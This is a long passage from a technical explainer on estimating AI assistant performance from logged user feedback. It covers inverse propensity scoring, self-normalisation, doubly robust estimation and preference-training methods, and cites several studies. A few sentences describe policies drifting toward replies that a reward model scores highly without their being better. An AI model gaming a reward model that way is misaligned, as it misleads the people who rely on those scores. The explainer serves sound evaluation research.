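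The average clipped weight shows how large the bias could be. For "always C" it is 0.2 rather than 1, so clipping has removed 80% of the weight. Because rewards lie between 0 and 1, the removed weight could have added anywhere from 0 to 0.8 to the estimate. That range is too wide to be useful, but it does show that the low score came from the cap rather than from users' feedback.

Swaminathan and Joachims suggest setting the cap near the largest propensity divided by the smallest. In this log that is 0.90/0.01 = 90, which lowers C's estimate only to 0.072 and leaves most of the noise. They also warn that the effect of clipping depends on the sign of the reward. When the worst outcome counts as 0 and better outcomes as more, clipping can only lower the expected estimate, which is a cautious error. If a complaint counts as −1 and everything else as 0, clipping makes a poorly covered candidate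 look less harmful than it is. A company can avoid this by counting a complaint as 0 and no complaint as 1.

Other methods reduce large weights more gradually. *Log-Sum-Exponential Estimator for Off-Policy Evaluation and Learning* (2025) lists several, including exponential smoothing and a power mean. They also lower variance but add some bias.

### Self-normalisation

The number of times the logging policy takes an action is random. Suppose the log had contained 125 flattering replies instead of 100, with ten thumbs-up. The thumbs-up rate among those replies would still be 8%, but IPS would give 10 × 100/10,000 = 10%. If all 125 replies had received a thumbs-up, IPS would give 125%.

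The self-normalised estimator, SNIPS, divides by the sum of the weights instead of the number of records:

$$\hat V_{\text{SNIPS}}(\pi)=\frac{\sum_i w_i r_i}{\sum_i w_i}$$

This gives the sensible answer in both cases, 8% and 100%. *The Self-Normalized Estimator for Counterfactual Learning* (Swaminathan and Joachims, 2015) shows that the estimate stays within the range of the observed rewards, and that adding a constant to every reward raises the estimate by exactly that constant. Neither is true of plain IPS. SNIPS has a small bias because it is a ratio of two random quantities, but the bias disappears as the log grows. In the actual three-style log, the weights for "always C" add up to exactly 10,000, so SNIPS also gives 0.080. The estimate still depends on only eight thumbs-up, and its standard error is 0.027.

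Self-normalisation helps most where the weights vary most. *Adaptive Doubly Robust Off-Policy Evaluation for Ranking Policies under Diverse User Behavior* (2026) tested it on a version of IPS for ranked lists. For lists of 14 items, it reduced the variance from 313.7 to 6.5 but raised the squared bias from 1.0 to 4.0, so the mean squared error, which is their sum, fell from 314.8 to 10.6. In another condition, where the weights varied less, the mean squared error fell only from 1.51 to 1.36. *Uncertainty Quantification and Causal Considerations for Off-Policy Decision Making* (2025) found cases on synthetic data where self-normalisation made almost no difference or slightly increased the error.

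SNIPS handles missing coverage differently from IPS, but not necessarily better. Suppose a fifth of requests are medical, the assistant never flatters in those conversations, and 8% of flattered users click in the others. For "always C", IPS gives about 0.064, as if no medical user would click. SNIPS gives about 0.08, as if medical users would click as often as everyone else. The log has no evidence for either assumption. A developer who searches for the policy with the highest SNIPS estimate can also exploit such gaps. *Multi-Objective Recommendation via Multivariate Policy Learning* (2024) points out that a policy's estimate can rise when the policy moves away from the logged actions, because this shrinks the denominator.

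Another way to reduce the variance is to subtract a constant β from every reward before weighting and add it back afterwards:

$$\hat V_{\beta}(\pi)=\beta+\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}w_i(r_i-\beta)$$

This estimator is unbiased for any β fixed in advance. Jeunen and Gupta (2026), in *Additive Control Variates Dominate Self-Normalisation in Off-Policy Evaluation*, prove that in large logs SNIPS behaves like this estimator with β set to the candidate's own value. The best β is the covariance of *w* and *wr* divided by the variance of *w*. With that β, the estimator is at least as accurate as SNIPS once the log is large enough. For "always C" the best β is 0.08, which is also C's estimated value, so the two methods tie. Jeunen and Gupta still consider SNIPS a convenient default for very small logs.

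### Checking the weights

When the propensities are correct and coverage is complete, the expected importance weight is 1 for any candidate. An analyst can therefore check the log by computing the mean weight before looking at any rewards. If the log recorded C's propensity as 0.01 when it was really 0.02, about 200 flattering replies would appear instead of 100, and the mean weight for "always C" would be about 2. With correct propensities, the mean would typically differ from 1 by about 0.1 by chance in a log of this size.

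Analysts can use the effective sample size and the largest weight to see when a few records dominate. Owen describes an attempt to estimate the probability that a software project with ten tasks takes more than 70 days. With the first sampling distribution tried, 10,000 simulated projects had an effective sample size of 4.9, and one of them had 43% of the total weight. When rewards are rare, analysts should also count the positive ones, because an effective sample size of 100 may come with only eight thumbs-up.

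Lefortier, Swaminathan and colleagues (2016), in *Large-scale Validation of Counterfactual Learning Methods*, ran such checks on 103 million advertising banners from the company Criteo. Each banner had between one and six slots for products. The system drew products at random, favouring those with high scores, and recorded the probability of the whole selection. With one slot, the average inverse propensity was 12. With six it was 3.5 billion, because the probabilities of the individual slots multiply. (The same thing happens with the words of a long text.)

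The researchers then estimated how many clicks a policy would get if it picked products uniformly at random. The table shows clicks per 10,000 banners, with 99% confidence intervals.

| Slots | Logging policy | Mean weight | IPS | SNIPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 53.6 | 0.98 ± 0.01 | 48.0 ± 6.3 | 48.8 |
| 3 | 64.3 | 0.86 ± 0.09 | 62.4 ± 58.9 | 72.6 |
| 5 | 126.0 | 0.37 ± 0.12 | 58.6 ± 49.2 | 157.3 |

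With five slots, random selection would halve the number of clicks according to IPS, but raise it by a quarter according to SNIPS. The mean weight should be 1, because the logging policy could have chosen any selection, but it is 0.37 and its confidence interval lies far below 1. Much of the expected weight probably belongs to extremely rare selections that are missing from this log, which makes both the mean weight and its apparent uncertainty too low. SNIPS divides by this mean weight, which is much too small, and Lefortier and colleagues warn that SNIPS "can fail catastrophically" in such cases. They limited their benchmark to banners with one slot.

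### Results in recommender systems

*Multimedia Asset Personalization via Multimodal Embeddings at Netflix* (Kong, Abbasi and colleagues, 2026) reports that Netflix now uses IPS as its main offline measure for choosing the artwork and video previews that represent each title. Netflix sends a small share of traffic to a policy that picks images at random with known probabilities, and records the exact propensity each time. The developers consider this the most important factor in making offline measures track live results.

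Netflix compared three new artwork models with its existing system, which used a separate model for each of five display formats. One variant added a numerical description of each image's content, another merged the five models into one, and a third did both. In the offline estimates, the combined variant gained 5.7% on one format and between 1.1% and 1.7% on two others, and roughly matched the existing system on the remaining two. The other variants gained at most 1.1% and 2.2% on any format. In A/B tests lasting at least four weeks, only the combined variant clearly improved Netflix's main measure of how well members discover titles, by 0.127%.

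The offline estimates thus identified the variant that won the live test, but they predicted the size of its gain poorly, partly because the live test measured all formats together and used a different metric. Three variants are too few to show how often the offline ranking would be right.

Random traffic helps researchers compare the estimators. *Safe, Efficient, and Robust Reinforcement Learning for Ranking and Diffusion Models* (2025) used logs from the Japanese fashion shop ZOZOTOWN, where the deployed policy picked items uniformly at random. Subtracting the best constant β gave a lower error than either IPS or SNIPS, in line with Jeunen and Gupta's theory.

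### Propensities reconstructed after the fact

Many logs contain no propensities, so analysts estimate them from the records. The simplest method is to count how often the old system took each action. This would work for the three-style log, because the assistant chose styles with the same probabilities in every situation. It fails when the old system based its choices on information that is missing from the log.

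*Offline Recommender System Evaluation under Unobserved Confounding* (Jeunen and London, 2023) gives an example with two items. One item satisfies 70% of all users. The other satisfies all of its fans and nobody else. Suppose that 40% of users are fans and that the old recommender shows each user the more suitable item 90% of the time, but the log doesn't record who is a fan. The niche item then appears in 42% of records (36% with fans and 6% with others) and satisfies 36/42 = 86% of the people who see it. If its propensity is estimated from these counts as 0.42, IPS estimates the value of always showing the niche item at 0.86, above the popular item's 0.70. The true value is 0.40, which IPS would recover if it used the true propensity of 0.90 for fans.

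The usual checks don't reveal the error. The counted propensities match the observed frequencies by construction, and Jeunen and London prove that the expected mean weight is still 1 for every candidate. In simulations with two million records, IPS with counted propensities selected the wrong item unless the old recommender had chosen almost at random. The size of the bias depends on the true propensities, so the analyst can't calculate it from the log.

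Estimating propensities with a statistical model can introduce further errors. *Constructing Effective Personalized Policies Using Counterfactual Inference from Biased Data Sets* (2016) notes that some estimates may be far too small, which inflates the variance, and that truncating them adds bias. In *Off-Policy Evaluation of Contextual Bandit Algorithms for Personalized News Recommendation*, Zhao (2026) reconstructed propensities for MIND, a public log of news recommendations, by assuming that the old system had ranked articles by a position-based rule. Most weights were close to 1, the estimates varied little when Zhao resampled the data, and IPS and SNIPS nearly agreed. But all of these checks used the assumed propensities, and Zhao had no live result to compare the estimates with, so they could be badly biased despite being stable.

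Reconstructing propensities can work better when analysts understand how the old system exposed users to its choices. *Inverse Propensity Score based offline estimator for deterministic ranking lists* (2022) derived propensities from a model of how likely users are to look at each position in a list. On industrial data, the offline estimates correlated strongly with live results but were off by a roughly constant amount. A constant error cancels when a company compares two candidates scored the same way, but not when it compares a candidate's estimate with the deployed policy's actual average reward. In the second case, a candidate that is worse than the deployed policy could appear better.

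## Reward models and doubly robust estimation

When used to evaluate "always C", inverse propensity scoring gives zero weight to 9,900 of the 10,000 replies in the three-style log. A reward model can learn from those replies too. It predicts the average recorded reward of any action in any situation, including actions that the log rarely or never contains.

### The direct method

The direct method fits a reward model *r̂* to the log and averages its predictions over the actions that the candidate would take:

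$$\hat V_{\text{DM}}(\pi)=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_a \pi(a\mid x_i)\,\hat r(x_i,a)$$

The direct method needs no propensities and avoids the large weights that can make an estimate unstable. In *Off-Policy Evaluation from Logged Human Feedback*, Bhargava, Jain and Kveton (2024) apply it to people's rankings of several replies to the same prompt. They note that the method relies on a learned reward model, as does reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the common way of training assistants on human judgments.

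The estimate depends on how accurate the predictions are for the candidate's actions, which may be the actions with the fewest records. Suppose an analyst fits a model that ignores style and predicts the log's average thumbs-up rate, 5.12%, for every reply. For "always C", the direct method then gives 5.1% with a standard error of 0.2 percentage points. The 95% interval runs from 4.7% to 5.6% and excludes the 8% that flattering replies received in the log. The standard error reflects the uncertainty in the average, but not the error from applying that average to flattering replies.

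Testing the reward model on fresh records from the same log would hardly reveal that it ignores style. This omission raises the average squared prediction error by only about 0.03%, because flattering replies are 1% of the log and individual reactions are hard to predict. Dudík and colleagues point out that analysts usually fit the reward model without regard to the candidate policy, so it may be accurate mainly for actions that the candidate would never take.

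The danger grows when a company searches for a policy that scores well on the reward model. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a survey, explains that this search can move the policy towards replies that were rare or absent in the original data, and that a reward model that is accurate on that data may not be accurate on these replies. According to *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (2026), the new replies can then get high scores without being better.

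Standard reward models give each reply a single score with no measure of uncertainty, as *RewardUQ* (2026) notes, so they do not show which predictions are unreliable. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2026) adds an uncertainty estimate to each prediction and calibrates it on held-out examples. Because these examples come from the same source as the training data, the estimates may become unreliable when the policy moves far from that data, which is when the company needs them most.

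### Correcting the predictions with the log

Doubly robust estimation starts from the reward model's predictions and corrects them using the recorded rewards:

$$\hat V_{\text{DR}}(\pi)=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big[\sum_a \pi(a\mid x_i)\,\hat r(x_i,a)+w_i\big(r_i-\hat r(x_i,a_i)\big)\Big]$$

The inner sum is the direct method. The remaining term applies inverse propensity scoring (IPS) to the model's errors, the differences between recorded and predicted rewards. If the model always predicts 0, the formula reduces to plain IPS. If it always predicts the same constant β, the result is the estimator that subtracts β from every reward before weighting.

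Suppose the reward model predicts 5% for flattering replies. The direct method then gives 0.05 for "always C". Of the hundred flattering replies in the log, eight earned 0.95 more than predicted and 92 earned 0.05 less. Each has a weight of 100, so the correction is

$$\frac{100\times(8\times0.95-92\times0.05)}{10{,}000}=0.03$$

and the doubly robust estimate is 0.08, the same as with IPS.

The estimator is consistent, meaning it approaches the true value as the log grows, if either the reward model or the propensities are correct. If the reward model is correct, recorded rewards differ from its predictions only by chance, so the correction averages zero whatever the weights are. If the propensities are correct, the correction equals, on average, the model's error on the candidate's actions, for the same reason that IPS is unbiased.

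The analyst should fit the reward model on different records from those used for the correction. A model that fit every logged reaction exactly would leave no errors to correct, so the doubly robust estimate would equal the direct method's. A common solution is to split the log in two, fit a model on each half and use it to evaluate the other half.

The correction still depends on coverage. Suppose again that a fifth of requests are medical and that the assistant never flatters in those conversations. The log then has no data to correct the model's 5% estimate for medical requests, while the correction raises the estimate for other requests to 8%. The overall estimate is 0.8 × 0.08 + 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.074, compared with 0.064 for IPS and 0.08 for SNIPS.

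*The Partial Testimony of Logs* notes that standard doubly robust methods, like IPS, assume that no unlogged factor influenced both the assistant's action and the user's reaction.

### When both models are wrong

Take one situation and one action with true average reward *q* and true propensity *p*. If the analyst uses the propensity *p̂* instead, the expected estimate is *r̂* + (*p*/*p̂*)(*q* − *r̂*). Subtracting *q* gives the bias:

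$$\text{bias}=(\hat r-q)\Big(1-\frac{p}{\hat p}\Big)$$

The bias of the doubly robust estimate is the reward model's error multiplied by the relative error in the propensity, averaged over situations and the candidate's choices. If C's true rate is 8% and the model predicts 5%, the model's error is −0.03. If the analyst also uses a propensity of 0.0125 when the true one is 0.01, the error relative to the propensity used is 0.2, and the doubly robust estimate has a bias of −0.006. The direct method would have a bias of −0.03, and IPS would have a bias of −0.016.

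When the reward model and the propensities both have large errors, the doubly robust estimate can be worse than either method alone. Suppose the model predicts a 20% thumbs-up rate for flattery when the true rate is 8%, and the analyst uses a propensity of 0.0025 when the true one is 0.01. The direct method gives 0.20 and IPS gives 0.32 on average. The doubly robust estimate averages 0.20 + 4 × (0.08 − 0.20) = −0.28, which is an impossible rate and further from the truth than the other two.

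Kang and Schafer (2008), in *Demystifying Double Robustness*, showed that this can happen with models that look trustworthy. They simulated a population with an average outcome of 210, where about half of the outcomes were missing. The analyst saw only distorted versions of the variables that determined both the outcomes and which outcomes were missing. In one sample, a regression on these distorted variables explained 81% of the variation in the outcome, and the usual checks found little wrong with either model. The table shows the root mean squared error over 1,000 simulated samples when both models were wrong.

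| Method | 200 people | 1,000 people |
|---|---|---|
| Regression (direct method) | 3.3 | 1.7 |
| Weighting (self-normalised) | 8.4 | 12.1 |
| Doubly robust | 13.0 | 157.2 |

The wrong propensity model gave some people whose outcomes were observed a very low probability of being observed, and their enormous weights multiplied the regression's errors. A larger sample is more likely to include such a person, which probably explains why more data made the estimate worse. Even the median error, which the worst samples barely affect, was 5.3 for the doubly robust method and 1.2 for regression. Kang and Schafer conclude that, in some settings at least, "two wrong models are not better than one."

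Testa, Chiaromonte and Roeder (2025), in *Rescuing double robustness*, repeated the simulation and found that the doubly robust method's 95% confidence intervals contained the true average in only 72% of the larger samples. They propose limiting the correction so that the estimate can fall only a small margin outside the range between the regression and weighting estimates. This cut the root mean squared error from 77.6 to 2.2 in their larger samples and made almost no difference when at least one model was right. The limit guarantees only that the error is not much larger than the larger of the regression and weighting errors. In the flattery example, with the margin set to zero, the limited estimate would be 0.20, still far above the true 0.08.

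A company that stores its propensities avoids this problem, because 1 − *p*/*p̂* is then zero and the estimate is unbiased however poor the reward model is. With reconstructed propensities, a poor reward model can bias the estimate, and it is also harder to state how uncertain the estimate is. *Doubly-robust inference and optimality in structure-agnostic models with smoothness* (2024) shows that, without further assumptions about the reward and propensity models, no method can guarantee confidence intervals that shrink at the usual rate when only one of the models is correct.

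### Why the gain is small for rare reactions

With correct propensities, the quality of the reward model affects only the variance. For a candidate that always takes one particular action in each situation, the 2011 and later analyses by Dudík and colleagues give

$$\operatorname{Var}(\hat V_{\text{DR}})=\frac1n\Big(\mathbb{E}\Big[\frac{\sigma^2}{p}\Big]+\operatorname{Var}(q)+\mathbb{E}\Big[\frac{1-p}{p}(\hat r-q)^2\Big]\Big)$$

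Here σ² is the variance of the reward for a fixed situation and action, which arises because some users click and others don't. Var(*q*) measures how much the average reward differs between situations. Only the last term depends on the reward model.

For "always C", σ² is 0.08 × 0.92 = 0.0736, and dividing by the propensity of 0.01 gives 7.36. The average reward is the same in every situation, so Var(*q*) is zero. With a prediction of 5%, the last term is 99 × 0.03² = 0.09. The total is 7.45, so the standard error is the square root of 7.45/10,000, or 0.027. IPS is equivalent to predicting 0%, which raises the last term to 0.63 and the standard error to 0.028.

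Even a perfect reward model would leave the standard error at 0.027. It would predict that 8% of users click, but not which ones, so the estimate would still depend on the eight who did. In general, when the reaction is yes or no, its rate is the same in all situations and the propensity is small, a perfect model removes a share of the variance roughly equal to that rate. That share is 8% for flattery, and would be 50% if half of users clicked.

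A model that distinguishes between users helps somewhat more. Suppose half of users never give a thumbs-up, the other half give one to 16% of flattering replies, and the log shows which half each user is in. A perfect model would then reduce the standard error to 0.026. A poor model can make the doubly robust estimate noisier than IPS, as any prediction above 16% for flattery does in the three-style log. Doubly robust estimation doesn't always reduce variance for ranked lists either, and *Adaptive Doubly Robust Off-Policy Evaluation for Ranking Policies under Diverse User Behavior* derives a sufficient condition for it to do so.

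Doubly robust estimation helps more when the reward is easier to predict. In *Doubly Robust Policy Evaluation and Learning*, Dudík, Langford and Li (2011) used nine public classification datasets. Each example has a correct label, so they could calculate a classifier's true error rate. They simulated logs in which a policy guessed a label at random and its only reward signal was whether the guess was right. That reward depends on the example and involves little chance.

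The doubly robust estimate had the lowest root mean squared error on seven datasets, tied with IPS on one, and was slightly worse on another. For images of letters, its error was 3.0 percentage points, compared with 4.9 for IPS and 21.3 for the direct method. The random guesses covered all labels evenly, so the direct method's large error came from its linear reward model, which was too simple for the task.

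The advantage was larger when the researchers trained new classifiers on the simulated logs. IPS fills in a zero for every label the policy didn't guess, whereas the doubly robust method fills in a prediction. On handwritten digits, using predictions reduced the trained classifier's error rate from 64% to 9%.

In another test, researchers used records of 3.9 million browsers to estimate how often people visited a web portal. The doubly robust method reduced the error by 13.6% on average compared with IPS, about as much as a third more data would. For "always C", the improvement is equivalent to only 7% more data.

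### Model-written replies

Xiang, Zhang and Cai (2026), in *OTROPE*, tested these methods on replies from language models. They used human judgments of replies from one set of models to estimate the win rate of another set, meaning how often people would prefer its replies to those of competitors. A panel of small language models served as the reward model. When the evaluated replies came from Claude 3.5 Sonnet and human writers, the direct method and importance weighting each misjudged the win rate by about 26 percentage points on average, while the doubly robust method was off by 13.

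The researchers had no access to the models' probabilities and estimated the weights with a classifier, so both parts of the doubly robust estimate could be wrong. They also point out that the reward model's bias can remain even when the weights are correct. If the log contains hardly any of the replies the candidate would give, most weights are close to zero and the correction nearly vanishes. If the assistant had flattered only one user in 10,000, about 37% of logs with 10,000 replies would contain no flattery, and in those logs the doubly robust estimate for "always C" would be the reward model's 5%.

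Xiang and colleagues' method, OTROPE, gives more weight to logged replies that are closer in meaning to the candidate's, so it doesn't need propensities. It reduced the average error to 7 points. The method works only if the panel makes similar mistakes on similar replies.

### Doubly robust training on preferences

In preference training, people see two replies to the same prompt and choose the better one. In *Doubly Robust Alignment for Large Language Models*, Xu, Ye and colleagues (2025) estimate how often people would prefer a candidate policy's reply to one from the reference policy, which here produced the logged replies. Their method, DRPO, then trains a model to raise this estimate, with a penalty for moving away from the reference policy.

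For each prompt *x* with replies *y₁* and *y₂*, let *z* be 1 if the person preferred *y₁* and 0 otherwise. A preference model *ĝ* predicts the probability that a person prefers the first of two replies. The estimate is the average over all records of

$$\frac12\sum_{j=1}^{2}\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[\hat g(x,y,y_j)\big]+\frac12\,(w_1-w_2)\big(z-\hat g(x,y_1,y_2)\big)$$

where *w₁* and *w₂* are the importance weights of the two replies. The first part is the direct method. In the correction, the weights have opposite signs because a choice that favours *y₁* more than predicted counts equally against *y₂*.

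The doubly robust estimate is consistent if either the preference model or the reference policy's probabilities are correct. The probabilities can be wrong when the replies came from another company's model or from a mixture of models. Preference models often use the Bradley–Terry model, in which each reply has a single quality score and the difference between two scores determines how likely people are to choose one reply over the other. This model is wrong if, for example, people prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A.

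Xu and colleagues compare DRPO with two common approaches. PPO-based methods fit a reward model and train the policy to score well on it, so an error in the reward model directly affects the result. DPO has no separate reward model and infers rewards from how far the policy's probabilities have moved from the reference policy's, so it is sensitive to errors in the reference probabilities. When the Bradley–Terry model holds, the upper bound on DRPO's loss depends only on the product of these two errors. The results for all three methods are upper bounds, so they do not prove that DRPO does better in every case.

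To test the estimator, the researchers trained a model to write positive film reviews. It beat the reference policy 68.1% of the time according to their simulated judge. They then made the preference model wrong by replacing its predictions with random numbers, and made the reference policy wrong by using a model without the relevant training. The error fell substantially when either one was right, but when both were wrong it was much larger and hardly improved beyond 800 comparisons. This is consistent with the theorem, although real preference models are rarely exactly right or purely random.

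In a second test, models summarised Reddit posts, and GPT-4o compared the summaries. DRPO substantially outperformed PPO and DPO, and beat all seven DPO variants tested, with win rates from 57.5% to 98.5%. The reference policy was known to be inaccurate for this dataset, which may explain part of the advantage. On dialogue, DRPO with a Bradley–Terry model won 57% of comparisons with PPO and did about as well as DPO. A version with a more flexible preference model did best. On a separate set of general instructions, DRPO only matched the DPO variants designed to tolerate flipped preference labels.

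All of these win rates come from language model judges. As with IPS, any bias in people's reactions, such as a preference for flattery, carries over into the result.

### A health coach with seven users

Ozolcer and Bae applied doubly robust estimation to the star ratings in their health-coaching pilot, in which users rated 280 of 350 replies over 23 sessions. To correct for the unrated replies, they also divided by the estimated probability that the user would rate each reply. This correction fails if satisfaction affects whether users leave a rating.

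The estimated total reward was 0.304 for always using a tool (95% interval 0.001 to 0.524) and 0.044 for never using one (−0.045 to 0.198), but the intervals overlap considerably. Always using a tool scored slightly lower on overall satisfaction and lower on the objective part of the reward, which includes whether the tools worked. Its total was still higher because Ozolcer and Bae gave tool success more weight for students with high health literacy and satisfaction more weight for the others.

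For students with low health literacy and high confidence in their own abilities, a coach that always called a tool lowered estimated satisfaction by 1.44 standard deviations compared with one that never did. The difference is very large but has no confidence interval. Ozolcer and Bae divided seven students into four groups, so at least one group's result comes from a single person. None of the students used a coach that always called a tool, so this harm is an off-policy estimate.

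That estimate relies on reconstructed propensities. The predicted tool-choice probabilities differed from the observed frequencies by about 16 percentage points on average, and 280 ratings are too few to fit a reward model that reliably corrects such errors. The intervals for the total reward come from repeatedly resampling the 23 sessions as if each came from a different student, so they probably understate how much the results would change with seven other students. The pilot gives developers a reason to check results by group, but it can't establish that frequent tool use harms confident people with low health literacy.

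## Evaluating language models from logs: long replies, conversations and users who choose their model

The health coach had only a few actions because the researchers described each reply by its tool and its length. If the action is the exact text of the reply, an assistant has an enormous number of actions and will rarely take the same one twice. The estimators still apply in principle, but their weights become extreme.

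### The weight of a whole reply

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and the probability of a reply is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. The importance weight of a reply with *T* tokens is therefore also a product:

$$w=\prod_{t=1}^{T}\frac{\pi(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}{\pi_0(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}$$

where *y*ₜ is the token at position *t* and *y*₍<ₜ₎ stands for the tokens before it. If the candidate gives each of 200 tokens a probability 5% higher than the logging policy did, the weight is 1.05²⁰⁰, or about 17,300. If each probability is 5% lower, the weight is about 0.00004. In a log of 10,000 replies, one thumbs-up with the larger weight would add 1.73 to the estimated thumbs-up rate, which cannot really exceed 1.

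In a simplified case, the logging policy chooses between two tokens with equal probability at each of 200 positions, while the candidate chooses them with probabilities of 60% and 40%. The average squared weight is (0.5 × 1.2² + 0.5 × 0.8²)²⁰⁰ = 1.04²⁰⁰, or about 2,550, so a log of 10,000 replies has an effective sample size of about four. The median reply has a weight of 0.017. On average, about half of the total weight belongs to the 0.3% of replies with the most tokens that the candidate favors.

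Coverage is also poor. A model that samples its replies may give every possible text some probability, but most texts are far too unlikely to appear in any real log, and many systems cut off unlikely tokens entirely. Fresh data from each new version would avoid the problem, but a company that wants to judge a version before releasing it has only the old log, so it must make assumptions about which replies are alike.

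### Treating the style or the prompt as the action

The simplest solution is to define the action as something smaller than the text, such as the choice of tool or the style of reply. In *Prompt Optimization with Logged Bandit Data*, Kiyohara, Cao and colleagues (2025) treat the prompt as the action. Their policy picks one of many additions to a request, and a fixed language model writes the reply. They argue that this takes fewer resources than retraining the model and does not risk undoing its safety training.

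Evaluating by style assumes that the candidate's replies in each style are as good as the logged ones. Suppose half of the direct replies in the three-style log were short, with a 4% thumbs-up rate, and half were long, with a 6% rate. For a candidate that gives only short direct replies, the style-level estimate is 5%, but the true value is 4%.

Schweisthal, Frauen and colleagues (2026), in *Generative Policy Improvement from Observational Data*, call this difference the deployment gap. For styles *c*, they show that

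$$V(\pi)=V_{\text{style}}(\pi)+\mathbb{E}_x\Big[\sum_c \pi(c\mid x)\big(\bar q_{\pi}(x,c)-\bar q_{\pi_0}(x,c)\big)\Big]$$

where the two terms in the inner brackets are the average rewards of the candidate's and the old system's replies in style *c*. Their method, PolicyLift, makes the gap zero by letting the old system write the replies. It selects a style and then samples from the old system until a reply in that style appears. The average number of attempts is one divided by the style's propensity, which would be 11 for a clarifying question in the three-style log and 100 for flattery. PolicyLift therefore excludes rare styles. It also can't improve how the old system writes within a style.

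PolicyLift learns the styles from the log by looking for groups of replies that predict the reward and occur in all kinds of situations. On a benchmark of personalised film descriptions, it raised the average reward from 0.103 to 0.236. A model trained on film ratings supplied the rewards, so no user reacted to the descriptions. On a headline-writing benchmark, the learned styles gained 0.048, but assigning replies to styles at random gained 0.040, and the error ranges overlap.

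### Using reactions to similar replies

Kiyohara and colleagues also propose computing weights for groups of similar sentences. A single sentence might have a probability of one in a billion under the logging policy and one in ten million under the candidate, which gives a weight of 100. If sentences close to it in meaning have a combined probability of 2% under the logging policy and 3% under the candidate, the weight for the group is only 1.5. Kiyohara and colleagues measure closeness by comparing embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a language model computes to represent a text.

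Grouping similar sentences relaxes the coverage condition, because the logging policy only needs to produce something similar to what the candidate would write. But it also assumes that similar sentences earn similar rewards. Wider groups reduce variance and increase bias. *Autoregressive Diffusion World Models for Off-Policy Evaluation of LLM Agents* (Liu, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) points out that two texts that differ only in a negation can have similar embeddings. Advice to take a medicine with alcohol and advice not to might then get the same weight and predicted reward.

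Kiyohara and colleagues used their weights to train prompt policies. In a simulation with 1,000 possible actions, their method did better with 500 records than the alternatives did with 8,000. On a film description task with 1,000 prompts, 50,000 records and simulated rewards, it improved the average reward about five times as much as the other methods did. Schweisthal and colleagues ran a version of it on the same kind of task. Its average reward was 0.268, higher than that of their own method, but its results varied much more between runs.

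OTROPE, Xiang and colleagues' method for combining a panel of small language models with human judgments, uses optimal transport to weight the judged replies. Optimal transport turns one distribution into another while moving as little probability as short a distance as possible, measured here using distances between embeddings. In its simplest form, the method matches each of the candidate's replies to the nearest reply that a person has judged. If 30 of the candidate's 1,000 replies are nearest to the same judged reply, that reply gets a weight of 0.03. OTROPE then takes the weighted average of the panel's errors on the judged replies and uses it to correct the panel's predictions for the candidate. In practice, it uses a smoothed version of this matching.

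The weights add up to 1 and can't become very large, but even the nearest judged reply may be quite different from the one being evaluated. When replies vary in many ways, the theoretical guarantee improves slowly with more data. If the embeddings effectively have ten dimensions, halving the part of the error bound that depends on the number of judged replies takes about 1,000 times as many judged replies.

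Xiang and colleagues tested the method on Chatbot Arena, a collection of human comparisons between chatbots. The table shows the average error in the estimated win rate, in percentage points.

| Method | GPT-4 | GPT-3.5 Turbo |
|---|---|---|
| Importance weighting | 41.4 | 27.2 |
| Doubly robust | 8.8 | 6.5 |
| OTROPE | 4.9 | 1.0 |
| One large model as judge (DeepSeek-V3.1) | 15.3 | 22.8 |

The advantage doesn't depend entirely on good embeddings. With a simple representation based on word counts, OTROPE still had or tied for the lowest error in three of four comparisons. All these tests used single replies.

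### Logs without exploration

Some systems always give their highest-scoring reply, so each logged reply has a propensity of 1 and every alternative 0. Lawrence, Sokolov and Riezler (2017), in *Counterfactual Learning from Bandit Feedback under Deterministic Logging*, studied this case in machine translation, where commercial systems usually show only the most probable translation.

With all propensities equal to 1, inverse propensity scoring reduces to the average of *rᵢ*π(*yᵢ* | *xᵢ*), the reward of each logged translation multiplied by the probability that the new system gives it. If rewards are positive, a system can maximise this average by giving every logged translation a probability of 1, including the bad ones. Self-normalisation prevents this by dividing by the average probability. But a system can still score well by reproducing only the best logged translations and neglecting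 the other sentences. Lawrence and colleagues therefore added a reward model that also scores translations missing from the log. Both corrections are control variates, the statistical term for related quantities used to reduce the error of an estimate.

In the experiments, a system trained on other kinds of text learned to translate TED talks from German to English. Its initial score was 22.76 on BLEU, which measures overlap with a reference translation. Self-normalisation alone added 0.67 points, and the best combination with a reward model added 2.02. Training on randomly sampled translations worked about as well, adding at most 2.09 points. A system tuned on the reference translations reached 25.58.

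Lawrence and colleagues suggest that the variety of sentences provided some exploration. The same German phrase occurs in many sentences, and the old system translated it differently depending on the words around it. A model that shares what it learns about phrases across sentences can use these differences. If an assistant had always replied directly, however, varied requests would not help evaluate flattery, because the log would contain no reactions to it.

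Evaluation was much less successful than training. The researchers used 10,000 randomly sampled translations to estimate the score of the system tuned on references. The self-normalised estimate was 4.0 points too high for TED talks and 7.8 points too low for news. The doubly robust estimate was 8.0 points too high for TED talks and 6.6 points too high for news. The starting system and the tuned one differed by less than 3 points, so errors this large could easily have made the worse system look better.

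The simulated training feedback came from comparing each translation with a reference, so it had none of the noise of real ratings such as those at eBay.

### Rankings of several replies

When people rank several replies to the same request, each record contains more information than a thumbs-up. Bhargava and colleagues define a model's value as the probability that people would prefer the first reply on its list to the others. Ordinary inverse propensity scoring weights each logged list by the probability of its exact order. But if people's preferences don't depend on the order in which they see the replies, only the set of replies matters.

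Suppose only two replies are possible, a direct answer and a clarifying question, and people prefer the question 70% of the time. The logging policy puts the question first in 10% of lists, and the candidate would put it first in 80%. The ordinary weight for lists with the question first is 0.8 / 0.1 = 8. The set-based weight is always 1, because both policies always show the same two replies. Each record contributes the candidate's probability of putting the preferred reply first, and the average is 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.62. The ordinary estimator has the same average but a much larger variance.

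In simulations with seven possible replies, which can appear in 5,040 orders, ordinary inverse propensity scoring did worst when people ranked all seven. A set-based doubly robust estimator was the most accurate. Its advantage shrinks when people see only a few of many possible replies, because the logging policy and the policy being evaluated then rarely show the same set. The method also needs a limited list of possible replies for each request, and it measures only relative quality, so a model can score well by putting the least bad reply first even when all of them are bad.

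### Conversations

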